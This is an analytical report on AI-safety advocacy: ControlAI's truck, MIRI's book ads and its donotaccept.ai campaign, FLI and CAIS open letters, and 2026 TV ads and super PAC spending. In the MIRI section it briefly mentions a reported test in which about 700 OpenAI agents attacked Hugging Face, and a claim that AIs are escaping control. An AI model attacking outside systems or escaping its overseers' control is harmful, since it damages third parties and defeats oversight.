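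The first claim is literally true, since the communique, known as the Bletchley Declaration, does not mention responsible scaling policies. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* summarises the declaration as an agreement by 29 governments to develop AI in a way that is safe and "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". But the declaration does encourage developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities, and such plans make up much of a scaling policy. ControlAI does not point to an earlier draft that endorsed the policies by name, and without one, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the campaign got anything removed. Negotiators might well have left out a phrase coined by American AI companies anyway, because China and the United States both had to sign the text.

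The safety policies that AI companies published for the summit count against the claim of a reversal. *On the UK Summit*, a LessWrong post from that month, reports that the biggest companies came under pressure to publish such policies and that all of them did, even Meta. The post calls this "an excellent development". Although the declaration left out the term, the companies still produced the kind of document that ControlAI had set out to discredit.

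The claim about Sunak is weaker still. He had promised to look into existential risk from AI months before ControlAI existed, and Samoylov congratulated the academic David Krueger and the Center for AI Safety on it at the time. *On the UK Summit* found that the declaration neglected existential risk and that Sunak's words at the summit were milder than his earlier ones. An international summit on AI would have put the subject on the front pages without a truck. ControlAI had also commissioned a YouGov poll, which gave reporters more to write about than the van did, since it found that 60% of Britons backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

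The Citizens, a British nonprofit that campaigns on democracy and data rights, targeted the delegates more directly. On 2 November, the second day of the summit, it bought online ads to be shown to people browsing the web in and around Bletchley Park. The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* describes AI-generated pictures that mocked Sunak for letting Twitter and Meta set his agenda. This approach avoided paying to reach tourists in Parliament Square, and interested delegates could click through to a white paper. The group published no figures for cost or clicks. It offered the press an image and interviews the same day, so it evidently hoped for coverage as well.

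Both campaigns criticized the summit, but The Citizens wanted nearly the opposite of what ControlAI wanted. Its director, Clara Maguire, said, "AI risks aren't frontier, they're here." She thought that talk of future dangers distracted the government from the harm that social media platforms were already doing. ControlAI later put more of its effort into online ads and lobbying lawmakers.

### Advertising a book

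Billboards and ads on public transport helped promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published on 16 September 2025. The title suited the ads unusually well because it gives both the supposed cause and the result in six words, and needs only the subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, to explain what "it" is. Most billboards about AI have little room to explain their claims, but anyone who found this one absurd or alarming could buy the book and read the argument.

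Someone who saw only the book's title on a bus would not have known that there was a treaty to support. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website, calls for an international treaty to ban the development of superintelligence and invites readers to march for one in Washington. MIRI also published a draft treaty alongside the book.

The sites and prices of the outdoor ads aren't public. MIRI (2025), a December appeal to donors, puts the organization's spending for the year at about $7.1 million, which includes salaries and research as well as the ads. It also says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than the book earned. The loss was expected, and the book was meant to raise an alarm.

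The launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went well by ordinary standards. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with its authors drew millions of views. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress, according to a retrospective by Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026).

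It is unclear how much the billboards contributed to this. The authors appeared on Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's podcasts, and people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed the book. Any of these appearances or endorsements could have sold more copies than a billboard did. MIRI could have estimated the billboards' effect by advertising in some cities but not in similar ones and comparing sales, but it has published no such comparison. In its appeal, MIRI wrote that it needed to hire someone to measure which of its messages worked, which suggests that nobody had been doing so full-time. It also thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

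### Refusing the terms

MIRI said in the same appeal that it expected to produce less new material in 2026 and to help other people use what it already had. It also promised a range of experiments in alerting the public. One of these was a large new campaign, donotaccept.ai, which MIRI launched in November 2026 around a short film it made with the agency Don't Panic. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) passed on a trade report that MIRI intended to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

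The campaign compares the development of superintelligence to the terms and conditions people accept online without reading. Its website, *Do not accept*, lists what AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for. The first term is "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control." Others concern how little anyone understands the systems, the companies' broken promises, the likelihood that everyone will die, and the companies' excuse that a rival would build the technology if they stopped. Each term has a list of sources. The list for the first term links to news that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

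In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development that it couldn't make safe. It dropped the commitment in 2026, explaining that a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. The slogan on ControlAI's truck in Parliament Square was crude, but the group was right, at least in this case, to doubt that such a promise would survive competition.

Visitors can then sign a refusal addressed to AI companies. They give an email address, so the campaign can count each person once, and may add a job title or a reason. This is a weaker request than the one on the Replacement.AI form, which sent a letter to a lawmaker. However, MIRI can contact signers later if they agree to receive updates.

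MIRI has not said what the campaign cost, but its budget from the previous December gives some idea of the scale. The middle projection for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach, with $2 million for staff and $1.2 million for programmes. MIRI's fundraiser then brought in just over $1.8 million against a $6 million target, and secured the available matching money. Unless other donors stepped in, MIRI may have had less to spend than it had hoped.

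rcc welcomed the attempt but doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. Neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence, and some viewers might confuse it with President Trump's recent use of "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI. The film asserted that superintelligence threatened everything people love, but gave no reason to believe it. Nearly everyone already thinks human extinction would be bad. A viewer needs to be shown why building superintelligence would lead to it, and for that they would have to visit the website. As a comparison, rcc imagined an ad claiming that scientists were trying to kill you, with a web address for details. Few people would look it up.

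Caleb Biddulph replied that the comparison was unfair. He said many people already distrust AI companies and know from films like *The Terminator* what it would mean for AI to turn on humanity, so the idea would not seem absurd to them. He found "artificial superintelligence" fairly self-explanatory, and thought the field had plenty of intellectual arguments but too few emotional appeals. rcc answered that an emotional appeal was fine if the emotion was connected to what the viewer should oppose, but that most people based their idea of present-day AI on bad helpdesk chatbots, which made *The Terminator* seem very far away.

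A third commenter, Seth Herd, thought almost any advertising was better than none. People expect causes that matter to advertise, he argued, so if they never see an ad about AI risk, they may conclude that few people care about it. On this view, the film can help by reminding viewers of a worry raised by news they have already seen, such as the Hugging Face attack, even if it doesn't persuade anyone by itself.

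Herd's argument applies better to the posters than to the film. A poster can do little except remind people that an issue exists, so it is reasonable for it to leave out the reasoning. A cinema audience has nothing else to look at, and has time for a few sentences on why a system smarter than its makers might be hard to control. Telling people that extinction would be sad is a poor use of such expensive time. But rcc and the people who replied were all guessing how newcomers would react. The number of signatures could help settle the question, but only if MIRI can separate people who signed after seeing the ads in a cinema or on a New York street from those who followed a link on LessWrong.

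## Open letters and the money behind them

Anyone who finds MIRI's refusal form can add their name, but the organisers of an open letter usually begin with people reporters have already heard of. Nonprofit staff write a short text, privately ask these people to sign it, and keep it secret until launch day, when they give the press the text, the best-known names and some quotations. After that, anyone can sign.

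Most people who sign an open letter have no part in writing it. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) drafted its 2023 pause letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everyone else first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Hundreds of famous people would probably never agree on a text if they could all edit it. But when they can't, a signature shows only that the signer could accept the wording.

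Organisers also look for signatories who disagree about nearly everything else. Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, both signed the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s 2025 statement on superintelligence. Their signatures made more news than another computer science professor's would have, though a professor would have added more expertise. In its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, FLI asked who would have predicted that both would sign.

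The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* and the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* both came with a note that the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures were worried. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. A researcher who fears superintelligence may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would laugh at her. Seeing their names on a list may lead her to speak up, even though nobody's opinion about AI has changed.

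In July 2026, employees of AI companies organised their own open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Like the employees who wrote to Newsom about SB 1047, they needed celebrities less than nonprofits do, because people assume that employees know what their companies are building. Nonprofits have to get that credibility from the people they recruit.

### What the organisers pay for

Neither the Future of Life Institute (FLI) nor the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) appears to have published the cost of a letter. There is no sign that either paid for signatures or coverage. They spend the money on a website, often a poll, and staff who draft the text, ask people such as retired admirals to sign, and answer reporters. FLI also has a data vetting team that reviews signatures.

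Promoting an open letter may cost little. FLI had more than 60,000 newsletter subscribers in October 2025 and could ask them to sign the superintelligence statement for almost nothing. The YouTube channel Siliconversations also made a video urging people to sign. FLI called the channel "our friends" and did not mention a fee.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 was probably the most expensive text to write. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that the coalition wrote it at several in-person workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. About 90 political, religious and community leaders went to a Marriott there in January without knowing who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). If FLI spent $1,500 a head on travel, rooms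 and meals, which is a guess, the meeting cost $135,000. Even several times that would be small beside the $8 million cap FLI set on its ad campaign that spring.

Open letters cost less than ads, but they give organisers less control over the message because reporters choose how to describe them. Fortune (2025) described the superintelligence statement as a call for a "moratorium", a word that at least one prominent signatory rejected.

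### From a six-month pause to 33 principles

| | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser and date | FLI, March 2023 | CAIS, May 2023 | FLI, October 2025 | FLI and a coalition, March 2026 |
| Demand | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | 33 principles, including that prohibition |
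| Signatures | 27,565 (May 2023); 31,810 (August 2026) | No published total | 71,390 (July 2026) or 134,015 (August 2026) | 908 people and 313 organisations (November 2026) |
| Checks on names | Failed before launch, then improved | Not explained | Email check, spam and duplicate filters, staff review | Institutional email requested |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made the most definite demand. It asked all AI labs to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The pause had to include all the key companies and be verifiable. If the companies did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute had no direct measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" and suggested using the amount of computation used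 in training.

Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and a few DeepMind researchers signed the letter. Somebody shared it on social media before the embargo ended, and others maliciously added false names, apparently including those of people who had never seen it. FLI then improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Some genuine signatories distanced themselves from parts of the text.

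In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its AI ethics framework. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited both as signs of momentum. But FLI listed the Center's president, Marc Rotenberg, as a signatory, so his group's complaint is weak evidence that the letter persuaded anyone new. The leading companies did not pause, as CyberScoop noted when FLI tried again in 2025.

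The letter's demand specified a threshold and a length, so everyone could see that it had failed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi regrets welcoming the letter, which he declined to sign. He complains that opponents have used it for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if all of those people had wanted that particular pause.

Two months after FLI's letter, CAIS published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who ran three of the companies that would have had to stop work under FLI's letter. They could accept the CAIS statement because it did not commit them to do anything. Bill Gates, Geoffrey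 Hinton and several professors in China also signed.

The sentence is mild, but it has been useful to campaigners because it lets them quote the heads of AI companies on the danger of their own product. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour of ControlAI write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, an appeal to donors, that no organisation has since persuaded the heads of all the top AI companies to sign anything as candid.

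FLI's 2025 statement is more demanding than the CAIS sentence and less specific than the pause letter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but the heads of those companies did not. Other signatories included Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope.

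The number of signatures is uncertain. In July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, of which 5,000 came through the campaign group Ekō. A month later FLI's main website showed 134,015. ControlAI (2025) had already written in November 2025 that more than 100,000 people had joined, which suggests the lower figure was out of date or incomplete, though ControlAI probably took its number from FLI. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post from launch day, plex (2025) had the impression that Ekō checked names less strictly. False Ekō signatures would explain only a small part of the gap, even if all 5,000 were false.

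No government has adopted the prohibition. In September 2026, several heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Future of Life Institute published a response, which is listed in its *Media room*. It is unclear whether the earlier statement contributed to the heads of state's call.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is longer than the institute's 2025 statement and includes principles on off-switches, monopolies, chatbots for children, labels on AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives. A teachers' union and a church can each find something in it to care about. But a union that signed because of jobs may have no firm view on superintelligence, so its signature is weaker support for a ban than a signature on the 2025 statement.

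The coalition allowed for disagreement among signatories. They agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, according to a PDF version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main US labour federation, added a statement warning against treating AI adoption as inevitable. The Project Liberty Institute noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also signed, though his company competes to build the most capable models.

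The total of 313 organisations may be a little high. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) lists several organisations twice, including the French Center for AI Safety and the Transparency Coalition, and one entry is just "Self". These entries matter far less to the coalition than the large unions and churches do.

FLI was already running its "Protect What's Human" ads when it released the declaration, and Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) covered the two together, so their effects are hard to separate. The article also reported that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House regard FLI's work as "doomerism" that would help China.

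### What the signatories of the 2025 statement agreed to

Critics complain that a statement broad enough for both Bannon and Rice to sign must hide disagreements among its signatories. The 2025 statement is a good test of this complaint because it is short and many signatories explained why they signed.

The statement's supporters did not all mean the same thing by a prohibition. FLI wrote in its newsletter that people had signed "to ban" superintelligence. Russell, one of the best-known signatories, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His comment appears in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a copy of the launch release. The definition of superintelligence also varies, from AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive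 tasks in the note above the statement to "most" cognitive tasks in the release. Developers might reach the second threshold years before the first.

The condition about science leaves open who counts as a scientist and how many must agree. People who build AI might reach consensus much sooner than computer scientists as a whole. The statement also requires agreement that superintelligence "will be" developed safely, whereas the equivalent principle in the declaration uses "can be". Scientists might agree that a careful team could develop it safely without believing that any existing company would. FLI may not have intended the difference, but a lawmaker drafting a bill would have to choose between the two wordings.

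"Safely" and "controllably" are separate requirements. A superintelligence that was kind to people but refused their orders might be safe, at least for a while, without being controllable. One that obeyed a dictator perfectly would be controllable but very unsafe. The statement rules out both but leaves open who should have control and how small the remaining risk must be. thezvi, who signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

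Some signatories seem to think nobody can ever meet this condition. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, the prohibition is permanent. Bengio described what scientists must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence". He and Fry agree about what companies should do now, but they would disagree about lifting the prohibition if a convincing control method appeared.

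Public buy-in is vaguer still. It could mean a poll, a legislative vote or a referendum, in one country or in all of them. Companies could also try to buy it with advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, recalled hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public" on very capable AI or people would not let it be built. Societies have rarely asked for consent before a technology existed, but a reader of thezvi's blog overstated this by objecting that no technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met such conditions. Most people were happy to have mobile phones.

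Dean Ball, who had also opposed SB 1047, thought these gaps made the statement counterproductive. He did not see how existing AI research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. He feared that enforcing the ban worldwide would require a global body with almost unchecked power. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that people can establish that they care about something before they work out a plan. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

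Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. He has a point, because a child labour law that half of employers ignore still helps many children, while one developer who ignored a ban on superintelligence could defeat its purpose. But Tegmark's example shows that a vague demand can be a reasonable start. The criticism is partly right, because the wording conceals disagreement over how a ban would work and when it would end. Still, the signatories seem to agree that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions. The pause letter's wording was more precise, yet some of its signatories also hedged within days.

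### How long the attention lasts

Miotti and colleagues argue instead that a statement can bring a "temporary spike" of media coverage but won't hold people's attention without a sustained campaign. They have an interest in saying so, because they were asking donors for $50 million a year to fund such a campaign. Their evidence is that ControlAI has held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had never heard of the CAIS statement.

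The pause letter and the superintelligence statement both gained most of their signatures within weeks of release. The pause letter had 27,565 signatures after six weeks and 31,810 more than three years later, so about 87% came in the first six weeks. The superintelligence statement had more than 1,000 signatories when FLI released it on 22 October 2025, over 15,000 by that evening and about 65,000 by the end of the month. There are two figures for its total. If the higher one, 134,015, is right, roughly three-quarters had signed within three weeks. If the lower one is right, about nine in ten had signed within ten days.

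These signature counts are a poor guide to how much attention a letter received. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 34,378 signatures for an earlier letter about autonomous weapons, more than the pause letter ever had, though the pause letter is much better known.

A letter can also be useful long after the coverage ends. When FLI launched its ads in February 2026, Combs noted in *'Protect what's human'* that FLI had brought together Prince Harry, Bannon and Rice a few months earlier. ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to support a text that opens by citing the CAIS statement, which the heads of AI companies signed in 2023, and 125 parliamentarians had done so within sixteen months, according to Torchbearer Community, a group founded by some of ControlAI's staff. Most of these politicians probably missed the original coverage, but ControlAI could still show them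 the signatures.

Signatures on open letters become less persuasive over time. Miotti and colleagues found that politicians were unimpressed by someone who had signed a single statement, because they would expect a person who feared human extinction to keep talking about it. thezvi suggests asking the people who signed the CAIS sentence in 2023 to reaffirm it. That would cost very little, and reporters would be at least as interested in who refused as in who agreed.

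## Television ads on AI rules and in the 2026 elections

Unlike the organisers of an open letter, a group that buys television ads controls exactly what its audience hears and can choose viewers by channel and state. But it pays for every showing, so television suits groups with millions of dollars better than those with prominent signatories. The Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran television issue ads about AI. In 2026 Public First Action and its super PACs spent much more on ads for and against candidates for Congress, and many of those ads did not mention AI.

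### Different clips for Fox News and MSNBC

On 30 June 2025, the Alliance for Secure AI began a six-figure ad campaign in the Washington area, as the Senate prepared to vote on the budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025), the group ran one ad on Fox News and Newsmax, whose viewers are mostly conservative, and another on MSNBC and CNN, whose viewers are more liberal.

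Both ads use clips of people their viewers already know. In the conservative ad, Senator Ted Cruz asks Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk puts them at 20%. Steve Bannon then warns that when technology companies talk about productivity, they mean getting rid of human workers. In the liberal ad, the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein predicts that AI will disrupt labour markets more than anything before it, and Senator Bernie Sanders tells viewers that their current jobs won't exist in 10 or 15 years.

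Both audiences therefore heard about jobs, but only conservatives heard about annihilation. The choice may have depended more on the available clips than on any theory of what conservatives fear. Cruz and Musk had already discussed the subject on Cruz's podcast, and both men were influential with Fox viewers. Cruz was an especially good choice because he had pushed for the moratorium. A Republican aide who saw the ad would have watched a leading opponent of state AI laws asking about the end of humanity. But the clip has the same weakness as the one of Paul Christiano on ControlAI's truck. Cruz's question shows that he had heard of the danger, not that he thought states should regulate it.

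The next day the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The ads had run for about a day, so they can hardly have caused this. Removal needed only a simple majority, so it would have passed even if the ads had changed twenty senators' minds. When a vote is that lopsided, a provision's backers have usually given up beforehand. If the campaign lasted a week or more, the Alliance spent most of the campaign's money after the vote.

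The ads may still have been worth the money. The Alliance was new, and the ads introduced it to Washington as a group that could talk to both parties. Preemption came back to Congress within months, and people who had seen the ads may have been more willing to oppose it. But that effect would be very hard to separate from the effect of the lobbying at the same time.

### Protect What's Human

To reach people far from Washington, FLI launched a campaign called Protect What's Human on 9 February 2026, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It was prepared to spend up to $8 million. Hardin put the initial spending in each state at six or seven figures. In North Carolina it was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online ads, according to Cardinal & Pine, a news site in the state. At $20 per thousand impressions, that would buy 60 million impressions, or five or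 six for each of the state's roughly 11 million residents. Many voters could have seen the ads several times, which the Campaign for AI Safety never came close to achieving with its billboards.

The two 60-second spots, "Hands" and "Wisdom", between them show farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, children riding bikes and parents talking to their children. In one, the narrator says that "our hands built America", that tools made people stronger and faster but never replaced them, and that no machine can feel proud of what it has made or give a boy his morals. In the other, the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with friends, teachers, coaches and first dates, and be able to think for themselves. The narrator adds that machines cannot raise children and that "we should have a say". Combs gives the closing text as "Protect what's human, regulate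 AI."

The ad's request is very general, and neither the narration nor the closing text names a bill, a regulator or a lawmaker. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, was more specific when he spoke to Cardinal & Pine. He wanted the public to demand government action and outsiders to test AI systems for safety before companies release them, as happens with new drugs. He called this the "bare minimum". At present, he said, a company can give a new system to several hundred million people without anybody knowing whether it makes them more likely to consider suicide.

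The comparison with drugs suits Aguirre's example, because researchers could measure suicidal thoughts in a trial. It is less helpful for the danger that people lose control of a very capable system, which a trial on ordinary users might not reveal. Still, Aguirre was asking for more than California or New York had enacted, since neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires an outsider to approve a model before its release. Viewers would not have learned from the ads that FLI wanted such a requirement.

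Hardin said FLI chose the five states because several were considering AI bills and large majorities of their residents supported regulation. The second reason doesn't explain much, since FLI claims such majorities nearly everywhere. All five states also had a US Senate election in 2026, and Hardin complained that ordinary people's views were missing from that year's campaigns. FLI did not give the Senate races as a reason, but a group that wants voters to ask candidates about AI would benefit from advertising in such states nine months before the election. Airtime in Iowa or Maine is also much cheaper than in New York or California.

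FLI's ads focused on work and children, although it had asked the world to prohibit superintelligence only a few months earlier. Aguirre still believed that AI threatened "the human race as a whole," and told Cardinal & Pine that people had a year or two to get a handle on it. But he admitted that this sounded alarmist and was difficult to take in. It is also hard to explain in a minute of television, whereas viewers already understood layoffs and teenagers' attachment to chatbots. Megan Garcia, who endorsed the campaign, had lost her 14-year-old son to suicide after his long conversations with a chatbot. Few state legislators would consider it their job to prevent human extinction, but they can do something about chatbots.

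Aguirre connects the two subjects by arguing that companies design AI to replace people, both at work and as companions, therapists and lovers. This is a reasonable way to introduce the subject, but a parent who found "Wisdom" convincing might be satisfied with a law that keeps chatbots away from children. The ads could therefore persuade viewers without advancing FLI's main aim, because such a law would do nothing to slow the development of more powerful models.

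FLI described the five states as a start. It is unclear which states came next or whether the campaign reached its $8 million limit.

### What changes when an ad names a politician

FLI's ads name no candidate, so federal election law barely applies to them. Express advocacy that a group pays for without the candidate's help counts as an independent expenditure. The buyer must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) how much the ad cost, which candidate it concerned and whether it supported or opposed that candidate. The report is due within 48 hours for most of a campaign and within 24 hours near election day. These reports are the main source for the AI news site Transformer's spending tracker, according to its *About This Tracker*.

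An ad can also praise or attack a politician without telling anyone how to vote, for example by asking viewers to thank a senator for standing up to AI companies. If a group broadcasts it to the senator's own voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, the law treats it as an "electioneering communication", and the buyer generally has to report it. Outside those windows, it is an ordinary issue ad. The FEC's *Public First Action Inc* lists the nonprofit itself, and not just its super PACs, as a filer of electioneering communications.

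The ads also differ in purpose, since FLI tried to make voters care about a policy, while Public First Action mainly tries to influence which politicians get to vote on it and to sway those watching from other districts. In a press release quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, its co-founder Brad Carson said that every dollar the group raised showed that "no elected official will stand alone" after backing AI safeguards. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, sends politicians the opposite message by attacking one of them. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that policymakers will at least listen to an industry that spends heavily on elections, and may be afraid of angering it.

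An ad meant to influence politicians doesn't have to mention AI. It can use whatever message is most likely to win the race, since politicians can learn from the filings who paid for it. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas, gave the paper a simpler explanation, that the super PACs back people who already agree with them. Both explanations could be true. If Roberts is right, an ad fails when the candidate loses, but if deterrence matters more, it could still succeed by showing other politicians that they would get help too.

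### Public First's candidates

Public First Action works with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. The third, Public First, had spent nothing on candidates by early December 2026 but had given Jobs and Democracy $2 million in June. Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads the Democratic side, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads the Republican side, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Splitting the money by party lets a Republican candidate accept help without seeming to share an ally with Democrats. Leading the Future has the same structure, with Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

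By 1 December 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $18.5 million on independent expenditures, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The Republican committee had spent $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Most of this went into primaries. In a safe district, the primary decides who goes to Congress. Few people vote in it, and many of them know little about the candidates, so ads are more likely to make a difference there than in November.

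Most of the ads that AI super PACs ran early in 2026 did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune criticized both networks for this and noted that voters could not infer a link to AI from names such as Defending Our Values PAC. An American Mission ad praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" and referred only to technology investment that would help defeat China. Particle News lists immigration, Donald Trump and health care as the ads' usual subjects. Political Bytes (2026) reported that in New York, Jobs and Democracy PAC defended Alex Bores against criticism of his former job at the data company Palantir.

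Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid AI in its ads, since most voters are sceptical of it. Public First's silence is harder to explain, because Carson insists that voters are on his side. He argues that worries about the cost of living and tech billionaires are inseparable from technology policy. That might justify an ad about prices, but hardly one about immigration. A better defence is that primary rivals often say much the same about AI, or nothing, so a PAC that wants its candidate to win has to talk about something else. But a candidate who wins that way has made voters no promise about AI, and voters have learned nothing about it from the ads.

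In Texas, Defending Our Values PAC spent about $1.5 million on Carlos De La Cruz, more than on any other candidate, and about $905,000 on Alex Mealer. On his website, De La Cruz supported both AI development and better security at AI labs. Mealer told the Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules with safeguards and would help turn President Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws deemed unduly burdensome. Public First Action campaigns to keep states free to regulate AI, so it spent heavily on a candidate, Mealer, who may vote against one of its main goals. It may have thought her the best Republican available, or hoped to win her over later.

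Jobs and Democracy PAC's support for Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat, fits its purpose better, because Allred wanted a federal framework that left state rules in place. The PAC spent about $400,000 on him, most of it after he reached a May runoff against Representative Julie Johnson. But Johnson had also called for AI regulation, and she criticized Allred for a campaign chatbot that spoke as his puppy and, she said, spread misinformation.

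### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, so he was the obvious target for Leading the Future. Think Big reported its first spending against him on 10 December 2025, while Governor Hochul was still deciding what to do with the act. By the end of March it had spent about $2.4 million, according to dated filings that Transformer collected. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported no spending in his favour until 17 February and had spent less than $500,000 by the end of March. It then spent more than $14 million in under three months. On 15 June, about a week before the vote, it reported a television buy of $144,558 and three digital buys, according to Citation Needed.

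Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC newly formed to oppose the AI industry's political spending, joined in that week. Wimbish (2026) reported in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* that its first ads supported Bores. In total, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million opposing him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district.

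The spending totals, $8 million on attacks and $15 million on support, are not enough to establish that the attacks were more effective. The attacks began two months earlier, and Bores might have done worse without the support. No one can observe how the primary would have gone without the ads. Near an election, stations must also sell candidates airtime at their lowest rate but can charge outside groups more, so a super PAC's money buys less airtime than a candidate's.

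The result also mattered less for AI policy than one would expect from the spending. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future had helped replace one supporter of AI rules with another, and Public First had spent $15 million on the race between them. The two candidates did differ, because Bores had already got a frontier AI bill through a legislature against strong opposition. But both networks were probably thinking more about other politicians, who would see what happened to someone who wrote such a bill.

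Those politicians learned that the industry would spend millions to defeat them, and that another group would spend almost twice as much to protect them but might fail. The attacks also hurt Leading the Future. After the primary, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned donation following protests from employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Both networks became more cautious. A few days before the November election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

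### Alliance for a Better Future

Public First Action announced a $15 million project in July 2026 to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. Another group, the Alliance for a Better Future, was already making the case to conservatives. It had launched in March and said it would spend at least eight figures that year. In the autumn it bought ads for four Republican Senate candidates. It spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine, $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa and $81,000 on Roger Marshall in Kansas, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

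Alliance for Better Future grew out of earlier campaigns to protect children online. Its launch statement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), lists conservative organizations such as the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and the Institute for Family Studies on the group's policy council. Its launch video showed parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children. The statement names no donors, and it is unclear who funds the group. White calls it a "conservative AI group" and counts its spending as AI money, but these labels describe the issue it campaigns on and don't show that AI companies fund it.

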